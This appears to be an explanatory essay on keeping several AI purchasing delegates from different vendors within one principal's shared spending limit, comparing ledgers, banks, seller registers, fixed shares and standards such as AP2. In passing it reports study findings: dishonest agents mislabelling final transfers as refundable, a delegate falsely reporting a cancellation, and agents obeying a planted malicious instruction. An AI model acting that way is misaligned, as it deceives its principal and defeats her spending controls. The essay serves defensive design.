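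The operator could allow only three questions for each purchase, but three answers would still narrow the 1,001 possibilities to about 125. It could also require a seller's signed offer with each question, so that a vendor could not ask about invented purchases, and show the studio owner every question. But a travel delegate comparing ten real hotels might have a good reason to ask ten times. The delegate could avoid most of those questions by choosing a hotel first and checking only that price, but it might have to start again if the answer was no.

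## What aggregation across vendors would require

Suppose the studio owner uses three delegates, each from a different vendor, and gives them a combined limit of $2,000 a month. In the first week of March, delegate A books a $900 hotel stay that she can cancel for a full refund until 20 March. Delegate B buys $700 of display materials that the seller will not take back. Delegate C signs a 12-month contract for design software at $60 a month, which she cannot end early.

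The failures of credit bureaus and loan registers point to eight things a system would need before it could hold all three delegates to her limit:

1. It recognises the same principal behind every delegate. If it takes her for three people, she has three limits of $2,000.
2. It includes every commitment that matters to the total, even if no money has moved yet.
3. Everyone who adds to the total measures commitments in the same way.
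4. A delegate asks before committing her, and the system checks the total and reserves the amount in one step.
5. It releases the amount when a deal falls through, but only once the deal can no longer cost her anything.
6. Someone can refuse a commitment that doesn't fit, and has a reason or a legal duty to do so.
7. The delegates have a rule to follow when the system is down.
8. She can get a wrong entry corrected before it blocks something she needs.

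Aggregation can fail because of a single gap. The American E-Tran system checked a central record before each loan but still let duplicates through, mostly because it did not connect two tax numbers to the same business.

It is hard to include every commitment that matters, because small ones can add up. A system that ignored purchases under $20 would be simpler, but it would miss $1,900 in spending if a delegate made 100 purchases of $19. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attacker who deliberately split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Separate caps let the full amount through, while a shared ledger stopped it at $459,000 however small the pieces were.

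Some commitments have no price when the delegate makes them. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a free account can give an agent new powers without any spending. A more ordinary case is a free software trial that turns into a paid subscription. It adds $0 to the total on the day the delegate signs up.

An auditor also can't find missing commitments by inspecting the record. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compares two payment histories that left identical records, although one included an extra payment made outside the service. Any test that uses only the records must give the same result for both. To trust the total, the studio owner would have to close every route by which a delegate could commit her outside the system.

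### Three totals for the same commitments

Whether she has broken her limit depends on what she counts.

| Measure | Hotel | Materials | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value, or the full price of everything agreed | $900 | $700 | $720 | $2,320 |
| Cash she pays this month | $900 | $700 | $60 | $1,660 |
| Irrevocable exposure, or what she would lose if she cancelled everything she could | $0 | $700 | $720 | $1,420 |

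She is $320 over the limit by face value, $340 under it by this month's cash, and $580 under it by irrevocable exposure. A total that mixes these measures is meaningless. For example, if each vendor reported the lowest figure it could defend, the record would show $0 for the hotel, $700 for the materials and $60 for the software, or $760 in all.

Each measure has a weakness that a delegate could trigger by accident. If the limit applied only to this month's cash, delegate C could sign 33 software contracts in March. They would cost $1,980 that month but commit her to $23,760, and she would start each of the next 11 months with $20 left to spend.

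Irrevocable exposure excludes anything she can still cancel, so ten refundable hotel bookings would add nothing to it. It can also rise without a new purchase. When the free cancellation period ends on 20 March, her total rises from $1,420 to $2,320, and a check that runs only when a delegate tries to buy something would miss the increase. The system would have to treat the deadline like a purchase, and either reserve $900 beforehand or cancel the room. Because she has only $580 left, it would have to cancel or ask her.

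Face value avoids both problems, and a vendor can usually calculate it from the contract. But using face value would block the software even if she had booked the hotel only as a fallback and expected to cancel it.

A delegate can also expose her to losses before it agrees to anything. Suppose she gives delegate B a virtual card with a $1,000 limit to buy the materials. Until the card is used up or cancelled, it could cost her $1,000. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger that counts the full limit of every card or other payment instruction the agent has obtained. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) recommends that crypto wallets show people what a signature permits instead of listing its technical fields. One such signature let anyone holding it "send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever." USDC is a digital token worth about a dollar.

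Currencies raise a similar problem. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that applies a principal's spending rules to her agents. The software keeps a separate total for each currency or digital token and does not convert between them. If the hotel charged in euros, the bill would not count towards a $2,000 limit. She would need a separate euro limit, and the two limits would not cap her combined spending.

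The best measure of her commitments depends on why she has a limit. Cash matters if she fears she won't be able to pay the rent in March, and irrevocable exposure matters if her plans may change. Face value suits a budget she intends to spend. A ledger could apply all three limits at once if each entry included the price, the payment dates and the last day for free cancellation, but its operator would then learn more about her.

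### Why separate checks cannot protect a shared limit

Heng proves that agents checking only their own spending cannot protect a budget they share. With at least two agents and any budget, there are two purchases that each fit at the start but together exceed it. In his example, two agents share a budget of 10 units, each correctly concludes that it can spend 6, and together they spend 12. Similarly, the studio owner's delegates make purchases of $900, $700 and $720, which each fit within $2,000 but total $2,320.

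Database engineers already knew about this problem. If two copies of a database accept changes separately and are merged later, some rules that each copy obeyed will always still hold, but a cap on a total can be exceeded even if each copy stayed under it.

Smarter delegates would not solve this problem, because when delegate C is about to sign, it cannot tell whether the other two have committed nothing or $1,600. If commitments are counted at face value, signing stays within the limit in the first case but exceeds it in the second. C can be sure of staying within the limit only if it refuses to sign, and a delegate that always refused would be useless.

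Heng proves more generally that an agent can guarantee an acceptable action only if at least one action is acceptable in every situation that fits what it can see. He tested this with 40 tasks in which an AI model had to work out the current version of a shared setting from a log. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event in the log. When Heng hid that event, leaving three possible answers, it solved between 12 and 17, even with more time to reason, a second model to check its work or a vote among several attempts. It solved all 40 again when given the missing fact in one sentence. Because Heng designed the tasks to depend on the hidden event, they show what happens when a decisive fact is missing but not how often that happens in practice.

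He offers two ways to keep agents within a shared budget. One is a common ledger that checks the total as each agent commits. The other is to divide the budget into fixed shares that add up to no more than the whole. The proof does not apply to fixed shares, because two purchases that fit within separate shares cannot together exceed the total.

Both remedies worked in Heng's test with a shared limit of 20 commands, though the first version of his ledger failed. It didn't count the commands the limit was meant to cover, and teams issued between 22 and 67 of them. Once the ledger counted those commands, it enforced the limit in every run, refusing between 1 and 32 further attempts. If the studio owner's limit was on commitments, a ledger that counted her card payments would have the same fault.

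The teams with fixed shares also did somewhat better work, averaging 0.96 out of 1 against 0.87 for those with the ledger. But the teams with the ledger had to meet an extra sign-off requirement, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed shares are better.

### Charging for what could be lost

Heng's ledger counted commands, which are all alike, but purchases differ from one another. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation shows that the results depend heavily on how much each purchase is charged.

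The imaginary trading day had 1,000 time steps. In quiet periods, each of the fifty purchasing agents had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase at each step. After a price alert, the chance rose to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. The agents would therefore propose about 24 purchases in the quiet periods and about 125 during the alert. The typical purchase cost about $15,000, and the organisation could recover an average of 75 percent of the price if it backed out.

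Under separate caps, the average loss was 2.4 times the $250,000 limit. The shared ledger reduced it to about 48 percent of the limit. Losses averaged less than the limit because the ledger reserved 52 cents for every dollar spent, while the organisation lost an average of 25 cents per dollar.

The ledger allowed all the ordinary purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of the purchases it triggered. By then the budget was nearly full, so later ordinary purchases had to wait for the next day's budget. Charging each purchase's likely loss to the budget was still much less restrictive than charging its full price. When some purchases were refundable and others final, agents could buy 1.8 times as much as they could under full-price charging.

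Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a simpler control that halted all fifty agents once their combined losses reached the limit. Even with instant information about losses, the total ended 3 percent over the limit. When that information arrived 50 steps late, the total reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control. These results are good evidence for checking before a commitment instead of watching for trouble afterwards.

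The results depend heavily on the charges being right. When dishonest agents labelled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77 percent of runs. Losses also exceeded it in 59 percent of runs when the price alert reduced the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent for every purchase at once. For the studio owner, a hotel booking that turned out to be non-refundable would be a small version of the first failure. The second would resemble the trade fair going bankrupt and all her suppliers refusing refunds.

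The price alert is an assumption, but there is some evidence that agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, researchers had planted a malicious instruction where agents working on different tasks would find it. On average, 84 percent of the agents that met the same instruction took the same outside action.

The design assumes a single trusted runtime, software that runs beneath all the agents and that none of them can bypass. It tracks which principal each agent works for, classifies each purchase, sets the charge and keeps the ledger. Such a runtime is realistic for fifty agents in one company, but three competing vendors would have to agree on who operates it and let it block their delegates.

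The ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran in the memory of one computer. Vendors on different computers would also have to wait for messages to travel between them and for the ledger to save each entry safely. The study supports the accounting rule but provides little evidence about whether rival companies could operate it together.

### When to release a reservation

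Once a delegate has reserved $900 for a hotel, the system needs a way to tell when it can safely release the money.

Nandi and colleagues describe a hotel agent that requests a $200 payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the request may still be waiting at the payment company and go through minutes later. The payment may also have gone through already, with only the reply lost. Nandi and colleagues argue that the service has to establish either that the payment has happened or that it never can. A timeout, a paused agent or a request to cancel is not enough to rule the payment out.

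Wang applies a similar rule. His software releases a reservation only if it never finishes signing the transaction. Once the agent has a signed transaction, the money stays reserved, because the agent could still send the transaction.

The best evidence that the $900 room was cancelled would be a notice from the hotel. A notice from delegate A would be weaker, since a faulty delegate could report a cancellation that never happened and free $900 for itself. If the hotel kept $300 as a fee, the system should release only $600. A refund does not always end a commitment. *Runtime Authorization* notes that an agent can get its money back and still have a working login.

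#### Repeated requests, outages and exceptions

A lost reply can also make the total too high. Suppose delegate B asks to reserve $700, gets no reply and asks again. Unless both requests carry the same reference number, the ledger may reserve $1,400 and block the hotel booking. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's guarantee assumes that the ledger counts a repeated request only once.

If all purchases stopped during an outage, a ten-minute fault could leave her without a room. A milder rule would set aside $300 of her $2,000 and give each of the three vendors a fixed $100 share to use only when the ledger is unreachable. The ledger would manage the other $1,700, so the total could not pass $2,000 even if every vendor spent its share. The hotel and the materials, at $1,600, would still fit within the $1,700, but the $300 would sit idle whenever the ledger is working.

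Sometimes the ledger will correctly show that a purchase exceeds her limit, and she will want to go ahead anyway. Counted at face value, the software contract would take her $320 over. If she raised her limit to $2,320 to allow it, the higher limit might stay in place for later purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for controlling company agents, separates approving a deal from raising a limit. When an agent proposes a $50,000 deal beyond its authority, a manager can approve that deal without changing the agent's limits.

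Wang warns that too many such requests could wear the principal down until she approved them without looking, for example if someone sent her 50 in half an hour. His software does not yet limit how many she receives.

### Four places to keep the limit

The ledger could belong to the studio owner, her bank could count her payments, or sellers could consult a register. She could also divide the limit among the delegates without a shared record. The table assumes that the hotel comes first and the software last, and that everyone uses face value where possible.

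| Arrangement | Result for the $2,000 limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A ledger held by the principal | The hotel and materials pass, and the software does not | Anything a delegate signs without asking |
| A bank or wallet that makes all her payments | All three pass, because she pays $1,660 this month | The $660 she still owes for the software, and payments from other accounts |
| A register that sellers consult | The hotel and materials pass, and the software does not | Deals with sellers that don't check it |
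| Fixed shares of $900, $700 and $400 | The hotel and materials pass, and the software does not | Money that one delegate leaves unused and another needs |

**A ledger held by the principal** suits her purpose best, because she sets the limit, chooses the measure and can enter purchases she makes herself. Making delegates obey it is difficult. In Wang's design, the software that checks the limit also holds the key for signing transactions, so an agent cannot sign without passing the check. Wang says this guarantee disappears if an agent can reach the key another way. Delegate C may not need a key, because many suppliers accept a contract when someone clicks a button or replies to an email. Her ledger would then work only if C's vendor had built the delegate to check it before agreeing to a contract.

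**A bank or wallet.** A bank can enforce a limit without any vendor's cooperation. But like the dedicated account for the trade fair, it would miss whatever she has agreed to but not yet paid for. If the hotel took payment on arrival in April, the bank would count only $760 in March.

With a crypto wallet, the limits a user approves may also be missing from the signatures that move the money. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examined how these limits carry over into the signatures. If a signature leaves out a limit, only whoever holds the signature can enforce it, and that may be the agent's own software or the merchant's server.

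A register that sellers check can catch a delegate that ignores its principal's ledger, because the check doesn't depend on the delegate. The seller also knows its own refund terms and would be the first to know of a cancellation. But the seller wants the sale, so it has a reason to misreport those terms. If the register counted only money the principal couldn't get back, a software supplier could describe its contract as cancellable so that it counted as $0 and passed the check. Merchants who get paid have little reason to consult a register, so the law would probably have to require it.

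**Fixed shares** need the least infrastructure. Nobody has to recognise her at another vendor, share records or keep a system running, though the vendors must still enforce their shares and use the same measure. The main difficulty is choosing the shares. Equal shares of about $667 would rule out all three purchases at face value, and the shares in the table work only because they match prices she would not have known in advance.

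Software can divide a budget automatically when one agent hands work to another. *Concordat* (2026) describes a library for building agents in which the second agent's allowance comes out of the first one's, so they cannot both spend the same money. Even so, an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 that handed over an allowance of minus $50 would have ended up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version. Such a library can divide the studio owner's limit only among agents that use it.

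She could combine two of these arrangements by keeping her own ledger and limiting the money in the account that pays for everything. A delegate that ignored the ledger could then pay out no more than the account held, though it could still sign contracts.

### What exists in late 2026

No current service seems to add up the commitments that delegates from different vendors make for a principal. This is hard to confirm, because a large company could have built one for its own purchasing without announcing it. Existing tools count payments through one account, spending under one authorisation, or the activity of agents that use the same software.

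The most developed public standard is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. A user who will not be present for a purchase signs an "open" mandate, which sets limits such as a budget. The agent then creates a "closed" mandate for each purchase. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, an agent can reuse an open mandate only while its purchases stay within the total budget. *ActWithin* (2026) reports that AP2 version 0.2, as documented on 20 November 2026, also lets a user limit how many times a payment recurs.

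AP2 would work well if the studio owner had one delegate and one mandate. With three vendors she would probably sign three mandates, and if each had a $2,000 budget, the delegates could spend $6,000 without exceeding any of them. A company that handled payments under all three could in principle add them up, because AP2 shares payment mandates with the firm that supplies the payment credentials and with the card networks. That company would then be in the same position as the bank. It would also need to count 12 payments of $60 as a $720 commitment from the start, and to include contracts she pays for outside AP2.

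The AP2 standard includes budgets, but not every product enforces them. Farigate, which checks agents' payment requests, records AP2 budget limits but does not yet enforce them, according to its documentation. To enforce a budget, it would have to remember earlier payments, and its developers list this as future work.

Some smaller software projects do keep a running total. Cycles, which is independent of Google, offers a package that developers can install to check a customer's or an agent's budget before an AP2 payment. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes a ledger that rejects any payment that would take a task over its spending cap. Either could be part of a shared system only if the studio owner's three vendors all connected to the same copy. Their availability is not evidence that any vendors have done so.

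Card companies are better placed to bring vendors together because merchants already accept their cards. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers and authenticates AI agents before they make payments on its network, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard has also published *Verifiable Intent*, a specification with sample software for recording what a customer authorised. That record travels with a transaction and should help settle disputes, but adding up three purchases is a separate task from proving that the customer authorised each one.

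At least one kind of system adds up spending across vendors, but only spending on the AI models themselves. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway through which a company's staff and software send requests to several suppliers of AI models. The company can cap what a person spends on all models together, on one supplier or on one family of models. Such caps are useful because running agents can be expensive. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) recount how two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days and helped run up a $47,000 bill. But the gateway would count only the few dollars it cost to run delegate A, not the $900 hotel that A booked.

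EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has made the proposal closest to a shared ledger. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the problem using a series of $70 purchases. The first three may fit the customer's instructions, but the fourth may take her over her monthly limit, even though her card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo's draft would create "Intent Services", through which authorised payment companies could register a customer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a purchase.

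If all three of the studio owner's delegates paid by card and referred to the same registered limit, such a service might be able to add up their purchases. The payment companies would still have to agree on how to count a refundable hotel booking and how to reserve an amount so that two purchases could not use the same money. If the software supplier required payment by bank transfer, her $720 contract would not appear in the total.
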